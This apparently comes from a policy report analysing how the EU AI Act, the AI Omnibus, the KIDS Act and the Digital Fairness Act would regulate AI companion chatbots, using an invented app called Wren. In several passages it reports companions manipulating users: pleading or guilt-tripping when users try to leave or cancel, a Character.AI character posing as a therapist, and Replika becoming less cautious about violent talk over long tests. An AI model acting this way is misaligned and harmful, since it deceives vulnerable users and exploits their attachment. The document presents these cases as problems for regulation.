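A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, or it can belong to a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Companionship is not one of them. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within those eight areas, so it could not add companion apps this way.

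A voice version of Wren might qualify as high-risk by another route. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a pulse. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a smartwatch that detects feelings from heart rate as high-risk. A companion that detects sadness in the user's tone of voice would probably be high-risk too, but one that reads "I want to die" in a typed message would not, because typed words are not biometric data. The strict rules therefore depend on the type of data used, however close the relationship becomes. They would cover the companions that come closest to the pastoral carers' attention to tone, but not the text apps that Whitton criticised.

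The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for classifying AI as high-risk under Annex I. The AI must be a product covered by the laws listed there, or a safety component of one, and the product must need certification by an independent body. Consumer products can qualify. Wren meets neither condition because none of the listed laws covers a phone app for conversation.

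A physical device comes closer to being high-risk. ElliQ contains a radio, and Annex I includes the law on radio equipment. But under the 2026 amendment, a product does not become high-risk if it needs outside certification only because of radio interference or use of the spectrum. Conversation is not normally a safety function, but a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, and the European Commission includes serious psychological trauma in harm to health. A talking toy whose chatbot could traumatise a child might therefore be high-risk, if the toy also needed outside certification.

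### An app that claims to treat depression

Wren's maker starts advertising the app as a treatment for depression. Advertisements count as evidence of what the maker intends, so Wren becomes a medical device and the company needs clinical evidence for its claim. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions generally belongs in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent certifier. That requirement would make Wren a high-risk system under the AI Act. If Wren fell into class I, where makers mostly certify their own devices, it would be a medical device but not a high-risk system.

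As a high-risk system, Wren would need risk management, suitable training data, logs of its operation and a design that lets people oversee it. For a chatbot that talks to someone alone at night, oversight might mean a clinician who receives alerts, reads the logs and can stop the treatment. This would largely meet the first demand of human-centric care, that people make the decisions, but it would do little to meet the second, because the clinician would not have to spend any time with the patient.

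The company could avoid all this by advertising "support on difficult days" instead. The same software with the same users would then probably count as a wellbeing app and return to the transparency tier. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, conclude that the maker's stated purpose decides doubtful cases in both the EU and the United States. A company that makes a medical claim therefore faces the strictest rules and has to prove the claim, while a competitor that only hints at one does not have to pay for a trial.

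There is still a good reason for the rule. A medical claim can persuade someone to give up medication or a therapist, which a promise of company is less likely to do. Defining devices by what people use them for would also absurdly include diaries, dogs and the radio, which help people manage low moods. A narrower test could examine how the product behaves. A character that introduces itself as a therapist, as one on Character.AI did, makes a claim about its purpose even if the company's advertising doesn't, and a regulator could treat it that way.

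### An app that sorts patients

Suppose a hospital installs Wren in its emergency department, where it chats to people in the waiting room and ranks them by urgency. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the system would be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, triage software may also be a medical device, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. If it is, the maker follows the certification procedure for devices. The amended Act has one starting date for Annex III systems and a later one for Annex I products, and it does not specify which date applies to a system that is both.

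The hospital would also take on the duties the Act puts on a maker, because an organisation that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose becomes its "provider". Wren's original maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn the app into a high-risk system. The hospital could then be responsible for software it cannot inspect.

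Annex III also covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is entitled to essential services, including health care, or to reduce those services. If a public home-care service used a stroke patient's morning chats to decide whether to cancel a carer's visits, the system would probably be high-risk. If a manager cancelled all the visits to save money and gave every patient the chatbot instead, which is the kind of substitution that worried Whitton, the system probably would not be high-risk, because the software would not have made a decision about any patient.

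| Version of Wren | Position under the AI Act | When the main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Text companion for lonely adults | Transparency tier | 2 August 2026 |
| Voice companion that infers mood from tone | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Treatment for depression that needs outside certification | High-risk (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency triage | High-risk (Annex III, and Annex I if a certified device) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
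| Company for patients on a ward | Transparency tier | 2 August 2026 |

The bans in Article 5 apply to every version, and medical device law already applies to the version that treats depression.

### Telling users they face an AI

The main duty for the ordinary Wren is in Article 50, which requires makers to design a chatbot so that people know they are interacting with AI by the start of their first conversation. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

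The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly apply the duty to tell users they are interacting with an AI to AI companions and robotic pets. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but national authorities will probably follow them. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the character an "assistant". Makers need not give the notice if it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI, but this exception is narrow, and an app open to the general public can rarely use it.

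One prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but the European Commission thinks companions will probably need periodic reminders, because users may form attachments or become dependent. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused. That would only partly help someone like BEUC's invented user "Maya", because a character could admit to being an AI and still claim to be a qualified therapist.

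The Commission's reminders address a real problem for users with dementia or little experience of technology. They offer less to everyone else, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trials became attached despite knowing they were talking to an AI, and nobody has yet shown that hourly reminders would change that. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief “Ethical challenges of AI companions”* objects that the AI Act focuses on disclosure, which is insufficient for systems that influence emotions over a long period. The Bennett School argues that the Act's drafters had traditional applications in mind, not digital relationships.

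The European Commission notes that a system that meets Article 50's disclosure duty may still be illegal under Article 5. Consumer law also prohibits misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, and a company selling a companion subscription may have to tell customers that the service is an AI before they sign up, even if this seems obvious.

Different authorities will enforce these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms, which would include Snapchat's My AI. Wren rents its model, so a national authority would supervise it. Two products that a lonely person uses in the same way could therefore fall under regulators with very different budgets and priorities.

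### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, nine months before most of the AI Act was due to apply. The Omnibus's official title is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, traces how each part changed during the negotiations.

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards and other tools were ready, to give companies time to adapt. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. They moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

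Other changes were closer to a compromise:

- **AI literacy:** The Commission proposed to drop the literacy duty on companies altogether, and Parliament saved it in the weaker form that Whitton criticised.
- **Marking of AI content:** Makers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 received four extra months, until 2 December. The Commission and the Council had wanted six, and Parliament three.
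- **Product laws:** Parliament wanted to move all the product-safety laws to the part of Annex I where the AI Act's duties do not apply directly. The final text moves only machinery, so medical devices stay under the high-risk rules.
- **Sexual images:** From 2 December 2026 the Act bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This was not in the Commission's proposal.

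The decision on medical devices matters most for care. But the Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can relax the AI Act's duties because a product law gives equal protection. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, so the Commission's choice will partly determine whether a depression app ever has to meet all the high-risk duties.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Abstentions rose to 174 in the final vote in June, a week after Whitton spoke. The Council agreed on 29 June, the Official Journal published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

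### The speech and the final text

Whitton was right that ordinary companions face only light duties under the AI Act. Their tier is usually called "limited risk", but that name is informal, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) refer to "transparency risks" instead. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, but it does not sort chatbots into risk tiers.

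Whitton counted 26 months from the speech to the later starting date, but the Omnibus postponed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for regulated products. Even without the Omnibus, a hospital patient in June 2026 would have had to wait about two months for the rules on emergency triage software and 14 months for those on AI in a certified medical device.

Medical device law already requires clinical evidence, and often outside certification, for AI that diagnoses disease, and the GDPR protects patients' data, so "unregulated" is too strong a word for this period. The delay postpones the duties specific to AI, such as human oversight and checks on training data.

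The delay changes very little for companion apps. Wren has no high-risk duties to postpone, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra months for marking content do not apply to the duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. A companion that sends users generated pictures of itself had until 2 December to mark them, but this is a minor feature. Only companions that read emotions from voices or faces, or that make medical claims, have gained much time. The speech's complaints about companions and about the Omnibus are therefore largely separate, and reversing the delay would not have filled the gap in the rules on companions.

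Whitton had stronger grounds than the speech gave for warning that some systems might permanently escape the high-risk duties. Under Article 111, those duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date. That date was originally 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, but is now the date the duties start for each group. Makers of regulated products therefore have two more years to put systems on the market under the old rules, although their duties were delayed by only one year. The European Union also clarified that the exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units afterwards.

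A firm that sells the first copy of an emergency triage system in November 2027 can keep supplying it to private hospitals for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so the rules would eventually protect public hospitals. Frequent updates will also bring many AI products under the rules, but the exemption gives firms a reason to delay significant improvements.

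The final text also falls short of what Whitton wanted on AI literacy. In the speech, Whitton asked for measurable compliance, but the law now rules out requiring any individual to reach a set level of knowledge. A care home that buys companion devices must still consider the residents who will use them when it decides what to teach its staff, and a European board of national regulators will recommend common objectives. Inspectors can check whether training took place, but the law gives them no standard for judging whether it worked.

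### The case for delay and the objections

The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were lacking and that national authorities and certification arrangements were late, so enforcing the duties on time would have cost companies more than lawmakers had expected. Arba Kokalari, one of the two MEPs who led the work, described the delay as "pressing the pause button" for entrepreneurs and engineers, according to the European Parliament. The other, Michael McNamara, argued that it created legal certainty and kept the Act's structure.

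These reasons carry weight in health care. If a diagnostic tool needs a certificate and too few bodies can issue one, hospitals may lose a useful tool or wait years for it. Small firms would suffer most, since large companies can pay lawyers to guess what a future standard will require. Fixed dates are also better for patients than the Commission's first plan, which made the wait depend on when the standards were finished.

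The official claim that the changes do not reduce protection is harder to accept. Patients who would have had the high-risk safeguards in August 2026 or 2027 now have to wait, and some private patients may never get them for tools already on sale. Lawmakers also postponed the duty of hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk AI to people with the training and authority to intervene, although hospitals could have done this without the missing standards.

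The children's rights network Eurochild put the objections to MEPs in February in *Children’s Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint letter from more than 80 organisations and experts, including Mental Health Europe and Don Bosco International, which also took part in the June seminar. The letter argues that any delay leaves children exposed for longer in places such as schools and health care, and it asks MEPs to "make children the exception". It does not mention companion apps.

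| Request in the letter | Final text |
|---|---|
| Keep the original dates for systems likely to interact with or affect children | Refused: the same new dates apply to everyone |
| Keep the duty to register systems that makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Accepted, with a shorter form |
| Ban "nudifying" tools | Accepted, from 2 December 2026 |
| Bar the use of children's data to detect bias | Refused, but companies may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards |

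The exception for children would have been hard to apply. Children visit emergency departments, and many have phones, so "likely to interact with or affect children" could describe most high-risk systems in health care. Lawmakers would have had to abandon much of the delay or argue over every product. A narrower exception for systems designed for schools or paediatric wards would have been workable and would have protected children in the settings that most concerned the letter's signatories.

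Even the full exception would have changed little for a teenager who talks to a companion app at home. The app would still have been in the transparency tier, where the duties were never delayed. Stronger protection for that teenager would need new rules, which the Commission proposed in the autumn.

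## The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act proposals

In 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that deal with chatbots acting as friends. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would protect under-18s online, and the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would rewrite EU consumer law for all ages. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that no earlier EU legislative text used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions, the articles that create legal duties.

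### From an age limit to parental controls

The European Parliament had asked for stricter rules in *Protection of minors online* (2025), a non-binding resolution adopted on 26 November. It called for an EU-wide age of 16, below which children would need a parent's consent to use social media or AI companions. The resolution argues that minors are more vulnerable to companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing, but the evidence in its preamble is about smartphones, games and social media, and none is specific to companions.

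The age limit for companions changed several times before the Commission acted. In July 2026 a report commissioned by the Commission advised against letting under-13s use digital services, including AI companions, unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). Days before the proposal's launch, Reuters saw a draft that restricted chatbots for under-15s, according to TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026). The published proposal has no minimum age for chatbots.

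The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* sets 15 as the age at which children may open their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Parents could set up a restricted "mini-account" for children of 13 and 14, limited to an hour's use a day. Under-13s could use chatbots only if a parent enables and controls access (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

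Galissaire doubts that parents can do this and cites a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most of these services bar under-13s. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

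There is a case for treating chatbots differently from social media. Of the teenagers familiar with AI, 89% named at least one benefit, and many use it for schoolwork. An age limit on all chatbots would take away those benefits. A limit on companions alone would miss children who confide in a general assistant, as 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used AI did. Design rules, if they work, can cover both groups without shutting either out.

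### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the KIDS Act contains the rules for chatbots. The table lists its main duties, as explained by Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, along with the rule on parental tools.

| Duty | Limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Companionship itself stays legal |
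| Do not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations | Reuse is allowed where safety requires it |
| Assess the risks before release | Applies to firms of every size |
| Keep monitoring the risks after release | Micro and small firms are exempt |
| Inside social networks, video platforms and games, do not activate the chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and make opting out easy | Covers only embedded chatbots |
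| Let parents enable and control access for under-13s | No minimum age |

The article covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh criticises the two categories because it is hard to predict where borderline products will fall, but this matters little because the same duties apply to both. The UK government is taking a narrower approach, and in June it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay (2026) objects in *Intimate Functionality* that most teenagers confide in ChatGPT and do not treat it as a romantic partner. The KIDS Act avoids that mistake by covering general chatbots as well.

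The duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18, which is the default for all the proposal's design rules, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Chatbots will have to use age assurance, according to an EU official cited in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). This can infer age from behaviour or payment card details and is less strict than verifying an exact age. So Wren, the invented companion app for adults, could not avoid the duties by writing "adults only" in its terms. In Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock similarly warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new duties.

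Wren's maker would have to treat anyone who skips the age check as a possible child. Adults who refused to prove their age would then get the safer version of the character, while those who passed the check could get the version that pleads.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, but the proposed text is less sweeping. A teenager could still talk to a friendly character every day, and the provider would break the rule only if the way the character simulates a relationship is likely to make users dependent. Because likely dependence is enough, a regulator could act before a child is harmed and would not have to prove the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires.

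But the provider has to know where attachment ends and dependency begins. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. These are easy to recognise, and most would be easy to remove. Steady, moderate warmth is harder to judge because it involves none of those signs, and it appealed most to the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trials.

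Roeingh also notes that warm and agreeable replies can result from how developers train a model, which Article 14 does not expressly address. Since the duty covers "system behaviours", a provider would probably be responsible for such replies whatever their origin. This would be difficult for a firm like Wren's maker, which rents its model and may be unable to retrain it. It could only rewrite the character's instructions, which may not be enough.

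### The memory problem

Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot may not use what a minor wrote in earlier conversations, or any analysis of it, in later ones. The reasons given in Recital 32 of the proposal's preamble are that a lasting memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction. Roeingh calls this a paradox, because a companion that remembers an argument or a favourite song can deepen attachment by seeming to know the child, but one that forgets may miss that the child wrote about suicide the night before. The safety exception is meant to deal with this.

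Suppose a 14-year-old named Lena tells a companion app on Monday that her classmates are bullying her, that she has stopped eating lunch and that she loves a certain band. On Tuesday she writes only "same as yesterday". The band has nothing to do with safety, but the bullying and missed lunches might be early signs of danger or part of an unhappy week. The software must keep or discard each of these details on Monday night.

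If the company keeps only explicit mentions of suicide, it will lose the early signs, but if it keeps everything that might matter, it builds up a file of the child's worst moments, the kind of record recital 32 warns about. Character.AI held risk scores for some users alongside chats that it later put up for sale.

A safety note can also create the attachment that the rule is supposed to prevent. If the character greets Lena on Tuesday with "I've been worried about you since yesterday", it seems like a friend who remembers, just when she is most likely to lean on one. Providers could avoid this by letting the note change what the system does without letting the character mention it. The app might show a helpline sooner, stop a role-play or, in serious cases, alert a trained person. Lena would lose some comfort and might be puzzled by a helpline she hadn't asked for, but the app would remember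 her distress without using it to win her trust.

It is also unclear how much making apps forget would reduce users' attachment. Memory made little difference to most ratings in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, although the results may differ for teenagers or over a longer period. On present evidence, protecting privacy is a better reason for the clause than preventing dependence.

The clause would also make general chatbots less useful, because a homework assistant would forget that a pupil struggles with fractions. The words "by default" suggest that someone may turn the memory back on. If Lena could do that herself with one tap, the company behind a companion app would have every reason to prompt her, and the protection would be weak. Leaving the decision to a parent would make it stronger, although some children confide in a chatbot because of what is happening at home.

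Lawmakers will also need to define "conversation". If an app keeps one thread open for months, its maker could argue that the whole thread is one conversation and that no part of it is "previous".

### How a provider could test for dependence

A provider must assess the risks before release, when nobody has yet used the product for long. Any single message from a companion can look harmless. In Roeingh's example, a chatbot remembers that a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises always to be there, and this becomes a concern only when it happens week after week.

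At a Renew Europe seminar in the Parliament on 10 November, the Slovak MEP Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová said companies need to test how their chatbots behave "after weeks of conversation". Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) reports her example of a chatbot telling a child who tries to leave, "I'll be lonely without you". Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit against Character.AI ended in a settlement, gave the keynote.

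To follow this advice, testers, or software playing a teenager, could hold hundreds of exchanges with the chatbot and then try to leave, mention a new friend or ask whether it is sad. This takes days and puts no child at risk. BEUC's testers used a similar method to find that Replika became less cautious over time. But such tests find only the behaviour that testers think to look for, and they cannot show whether real teenagers become dependent.

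To find that out, a provider would need a trial with people. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a result that chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who become dependent in the two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Kirk and colleagues found one extra person with the dependency pattern they measured for every 23 given a warm chatbot, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. If the shares were 21% and 25.3%, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,500 people per group. A provider would have to recruit 3,000 teenagers, give half of them a version it suspected of causing dependence, and follow everyone for a month. Few ethics committees would welcome that, and the company might have replaced the model before the study ended. An average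 result would also hide differences by age, since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Providers would therefore detect dependence mostly by monitoring use after release. They can see which accounts are active at three in the morning, who deletes the app and comes back the next day, and how users react to an outage. This makes the exemption for small firms hard to defend, since monitoring usage data would cost them much less than a trial. The EU usually defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A firm of that size can run a companion app with a very large number of users because it rents the model. Lawmakers could base the exemption on the number of users instead of staff.

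The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports putting companions and general chatbots in a single framework, but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the work on the AI Omnibus, told the Renew seminar that chatbot designers should be able to explain how they tested for risks to lonely or distressed children. A provider that designs, runs and marks its own test has little reason to look hard for dependence, so independent checks may matter more than the exact wording of the duty.

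Families would still need a way to claim compensation. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and said it would assess whether to propose something new.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act covers adults as well as children. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argued in April that existing EU law was insufficient for AI companions and made three proposals for the Act.

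According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and move most of its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add nearly twenty new digital fairness duties. Some have nothing to do with chatbots, such as a ban on selling minors loot boxes, which are paid random prizes in games (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

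Article 10 bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces. An annex lists ten dark patterns that are illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among them. Just before publication, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reported that a leaked draft referred to AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong use. The proposal could therefore apply to companion chatbots used by adults, although companies would mainly have to provide an off switch.

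### What it would mean for an adult's companion

When a user tries to cancel a Wren subscription, the character begs them to stay. If it keeps begging after the user has decided, this looks much like the blacklisted practice of pressing people to reverse a decision. Wren's maker might reply that a character's words are content, not an interface, and the text would need to settle which they are.

When the user only wants to go to bed, Wren's pleading is harder to classify because no purchase is at stake. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) makes continuing to use a service a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects from distortion. A regulator could then argue that Wren unfairly pressures users into staying another hour. The test in consumer law is whether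 a practice distorts people's decisions, not whether it damages their health, so the regulator could avoid the dispute over harm that makes the AI Act's ban difficult to use against companions.

The proposal could also do more for lonely adults, mainly through Article 5(3). The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's bans leave loneliness out of the social and economic situations that companies may not exploit. Sibony and colleagues welcome Article 5(3), which recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and not only from categories such as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal counts loneliness among these circumstances because it can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, but complains that under the proposal being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough".

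The off switch would do little for that person. Turning off a companion's simulated affection removes most of what the user paid for, unlike turning off autoplay in a video app. The people who most need the switch are also the least likely to use it, because being dependent means finding it hard to cut down.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, would prefer such features to be off until users choose them. The Commission considered and rejected this, partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners, which wore users out until people blamed the privacy law.

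The comparison works for social media, but an opt-in would change little for companion apps. People download Replika because they want a warm character, so they would turn the warmth on immediately. A more useful rule would distinguish the affection users want from tactics few would choose, such as making users feel guilty for leaving or sending notifications claiming that the character misses them. Lawmakers could ban those tactics outright by adding them to the annex.

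### The objection to "addictive design"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the whole category. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also apply to books and television.

ITIF has a point about the evidence, at least for companions, since neither the month-long trials nor the review that Dolan reported established an addiction to chatbots. Surveys provide little evidence of addiction either. In the French study, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI, but Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction.

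However, a law can restrict a sales tactic without relying on a diagnosis. Consumer law already bans aggressive selling, whether or not the customer has a disorder. The comparison with books also fails for companions. A novel can be gripping, but it does not respond when a reader wants to put it down, whereas Wren responds when a user wants to leave. The objection is strongest against the word "excessive", which regulators could not apply consistently without some measure of how much use people themselves want. A ban on named tactics would not need such a measure.

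### Two sets of regulators

The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce the KIDS Act's rules on chatbots, while data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data. The ban on reusing a child's conversations could involve both sets of authorities. Consumer authorities would enforce the Digital Fairness Act, and the leaked draft allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

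Consumer authorities are national, but companies sell companion apps across borders. In 2025 Parliament asked for the Commission to have its own powers to investigate and act against companies that break consumer law across the EU. Alongside the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission has now proposed a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities. The proposal also bans conduct that undermines compliance with its digital fairness rules, which should make it harder for a company to technically comply while hiding the off switch.

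A pleading character could therefore break three laws at once, depending on the user's age and the harm done. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that a company might cite its off switch as a defence when an authority accuses it of manipulation. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 is not a defence under Article 10.

### Lonely adults, patients and residents

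Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The public could comment on the KIDS Act until 26 November, and the Commission will summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication even though lawmakers were rushing to meet a deadline, and the AI Act took more than three years. Both proposals may change a great deal over a similar period.

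If both became law as proposed, they would protect some of the people Whitton spoke about much better than others.

| User | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who talks to Wren | All the Article 14 duties except, for a small firm, monitoring | Applies too |
| A lonely 40-year-old subscriber | No protection after passing an age check | Ban on manipulative interfaces, and an off switch |
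| An adult patient whose hospital supplies a companion | None | Uncertain, because the hospital is the customer |
| A care-home resident with dementia | None | Equally uncertain, and the off switch may be unusable |

The KIDS Act would fill most of the gap for teenagers. It would also meet part of Agius's request at the June seminar for binding rules on age-appropriate design. Its age limit of 18 suits companions less well than social media accounts, because dependence on a chatbot may have more to do with isolation or illness than with age. A bereaved man of 70 who passes the age check could still use a character that the Act would keep from minors as too risky.

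Extending Article 14 to all adults would go too far, because adults are entitled to choose a companion that remembers them, and many would resent an app that forgot their late wife's name every morning. But the duty to test for and monitor dependence restricts nobody's choice, and it would benefit adults who pass an age check as much as children.

Both proposals regulate what a company does to its user. This is a difficulty for patients and residents when a hospital or care home lends them a companion, because the institution chooses the product, sets it up and may hold the password. Consumer authorities might still treat the maker as a trader dealing with the patient, particularly if continuing to use the service counts as a decision, but a resident with advanced dementia makes few such decisions. If a manager cancels a carer's visits and hands out devices instead, the maker may have followed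 every rule in both proposals, and the resident would have no grounds for complaint under either.

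## Proposed rules for companions in health and care

Rules written for care could bind the care institution as well as the app's maker, which neither Commission proposal clearly does. Professional bodies, researchers and campaigners have proposed several such rules, and laws in Illinois and Italy already cover part of the problem.

### A guaranteed person, and an honest count of hours

The National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), a British professional body, wants AI in mental health care to complement human support, not replace it. In *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, its evidence to a UK inquiry, the NCPS asks regulators to monitor how AI use relates to staffing levels in each NHS trust, and whether trusts introduce AI mainly to save money.

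Two rules would put that principle into practice. The first would give patients who are offered a chatbot the right to ask for a person instead and get one within a fixed time. Winter's right to human review would not achieve this, because it applies only to decisions. The second would bar care providers from counting a chatbot's time as care.

The second rule matters because of how hospitals report their work. Suppose a ward of 30 patients has two staff on an eight-hour night shift. That is 16 staff hours, or 32 minutes per patient. The hospital then installs a companion that talks to ten patients for an hour each, and takes one person off the shift. If chatbot time counts, the total rises to 18 hours, or 36 minutes per patient, and the ward seems to have improved even though staff time has halved to 16 minutes per patient.

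This rule would place little burden on a hospital, which could still cut the post as long as the cut was visible. The UBC experiment somewhat supports counting the two kinds of time separately, since texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

The guarantee of a person is harder to defend. A hospital with nobody to send could comply only by withdrawing the chatbot or making patients wait, so an unfunded guarantee would hurt the services with the fewest staff. Lawmakers could limit the guarantee to human contact that patients already have. The hospital could then offer a chatbot at hours when nobody visits, but could not use it to replace volunteers' evening visits.

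NCPS represents people whose work the software might replace, so its predictions need independent checking. The staffing figures it requests would supply the evidence.

### Therapy-like chatbots as medical devices

Current EU law classifies software as a medical device according to the purpose its maker states. TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025) summarises two papers that propose giving more weight to what a chatbot does. In one, Max Ostermann and colleagues argue that chatbots that give therapy-like guidance should need approval as medical devices. Unapproved chatbots would have to tell users that they are not medical tools, avoid posing as therapists, give only basic information and direct people to professional help.

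BEUC's test of Character.AI's "therapist" is good evidence for the rule on posing as a therapist. Deciding when guidance becomes therapy-like is harder. If answering a question about panic attacks made ChatGPT a medical device, OpenAI would have to certify a general assistant or train it to avoid distressed users. Regulators could more easily apply the medical-device rule to products that claim professional status or offer a structured course of treatment.

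The other paper, by Mindy Nunez Duffourc and colleagues, is about AI characters and proposes a "Guardian Angel", a separate AI that would watch for dangerous patterns in a conversation and warn the user or suggest help. Such a system might have caught Replika's growing tolerance of violent talk in BEUC's tests. But someone would have to run a second system that reads the user's most private conversations, and it would raise false alarms, as the software that screened Hyodol users for depression did.

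### A duty of care, and limits on advertising

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a European Policy Centre discussion paper, proposes a category between ordinary consumer products and medical devices. Systems would fall into this category based on how people use them, regardless of how their makers market them. Makers would have to involve clinicians in the design, monitor outcomes, refer users to professionals when appropriate and have a plan for closing the service. Makers could not make users feel guilty for leaving or present the chatbot as in love with them. To avoid these duties, makers would have to actively discourage people from using their products for health.

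Classifying products by use fits the evidence that most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants. Closure matters for general assistants too. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Users who had become attached to it protested, and the company brought it back within days.

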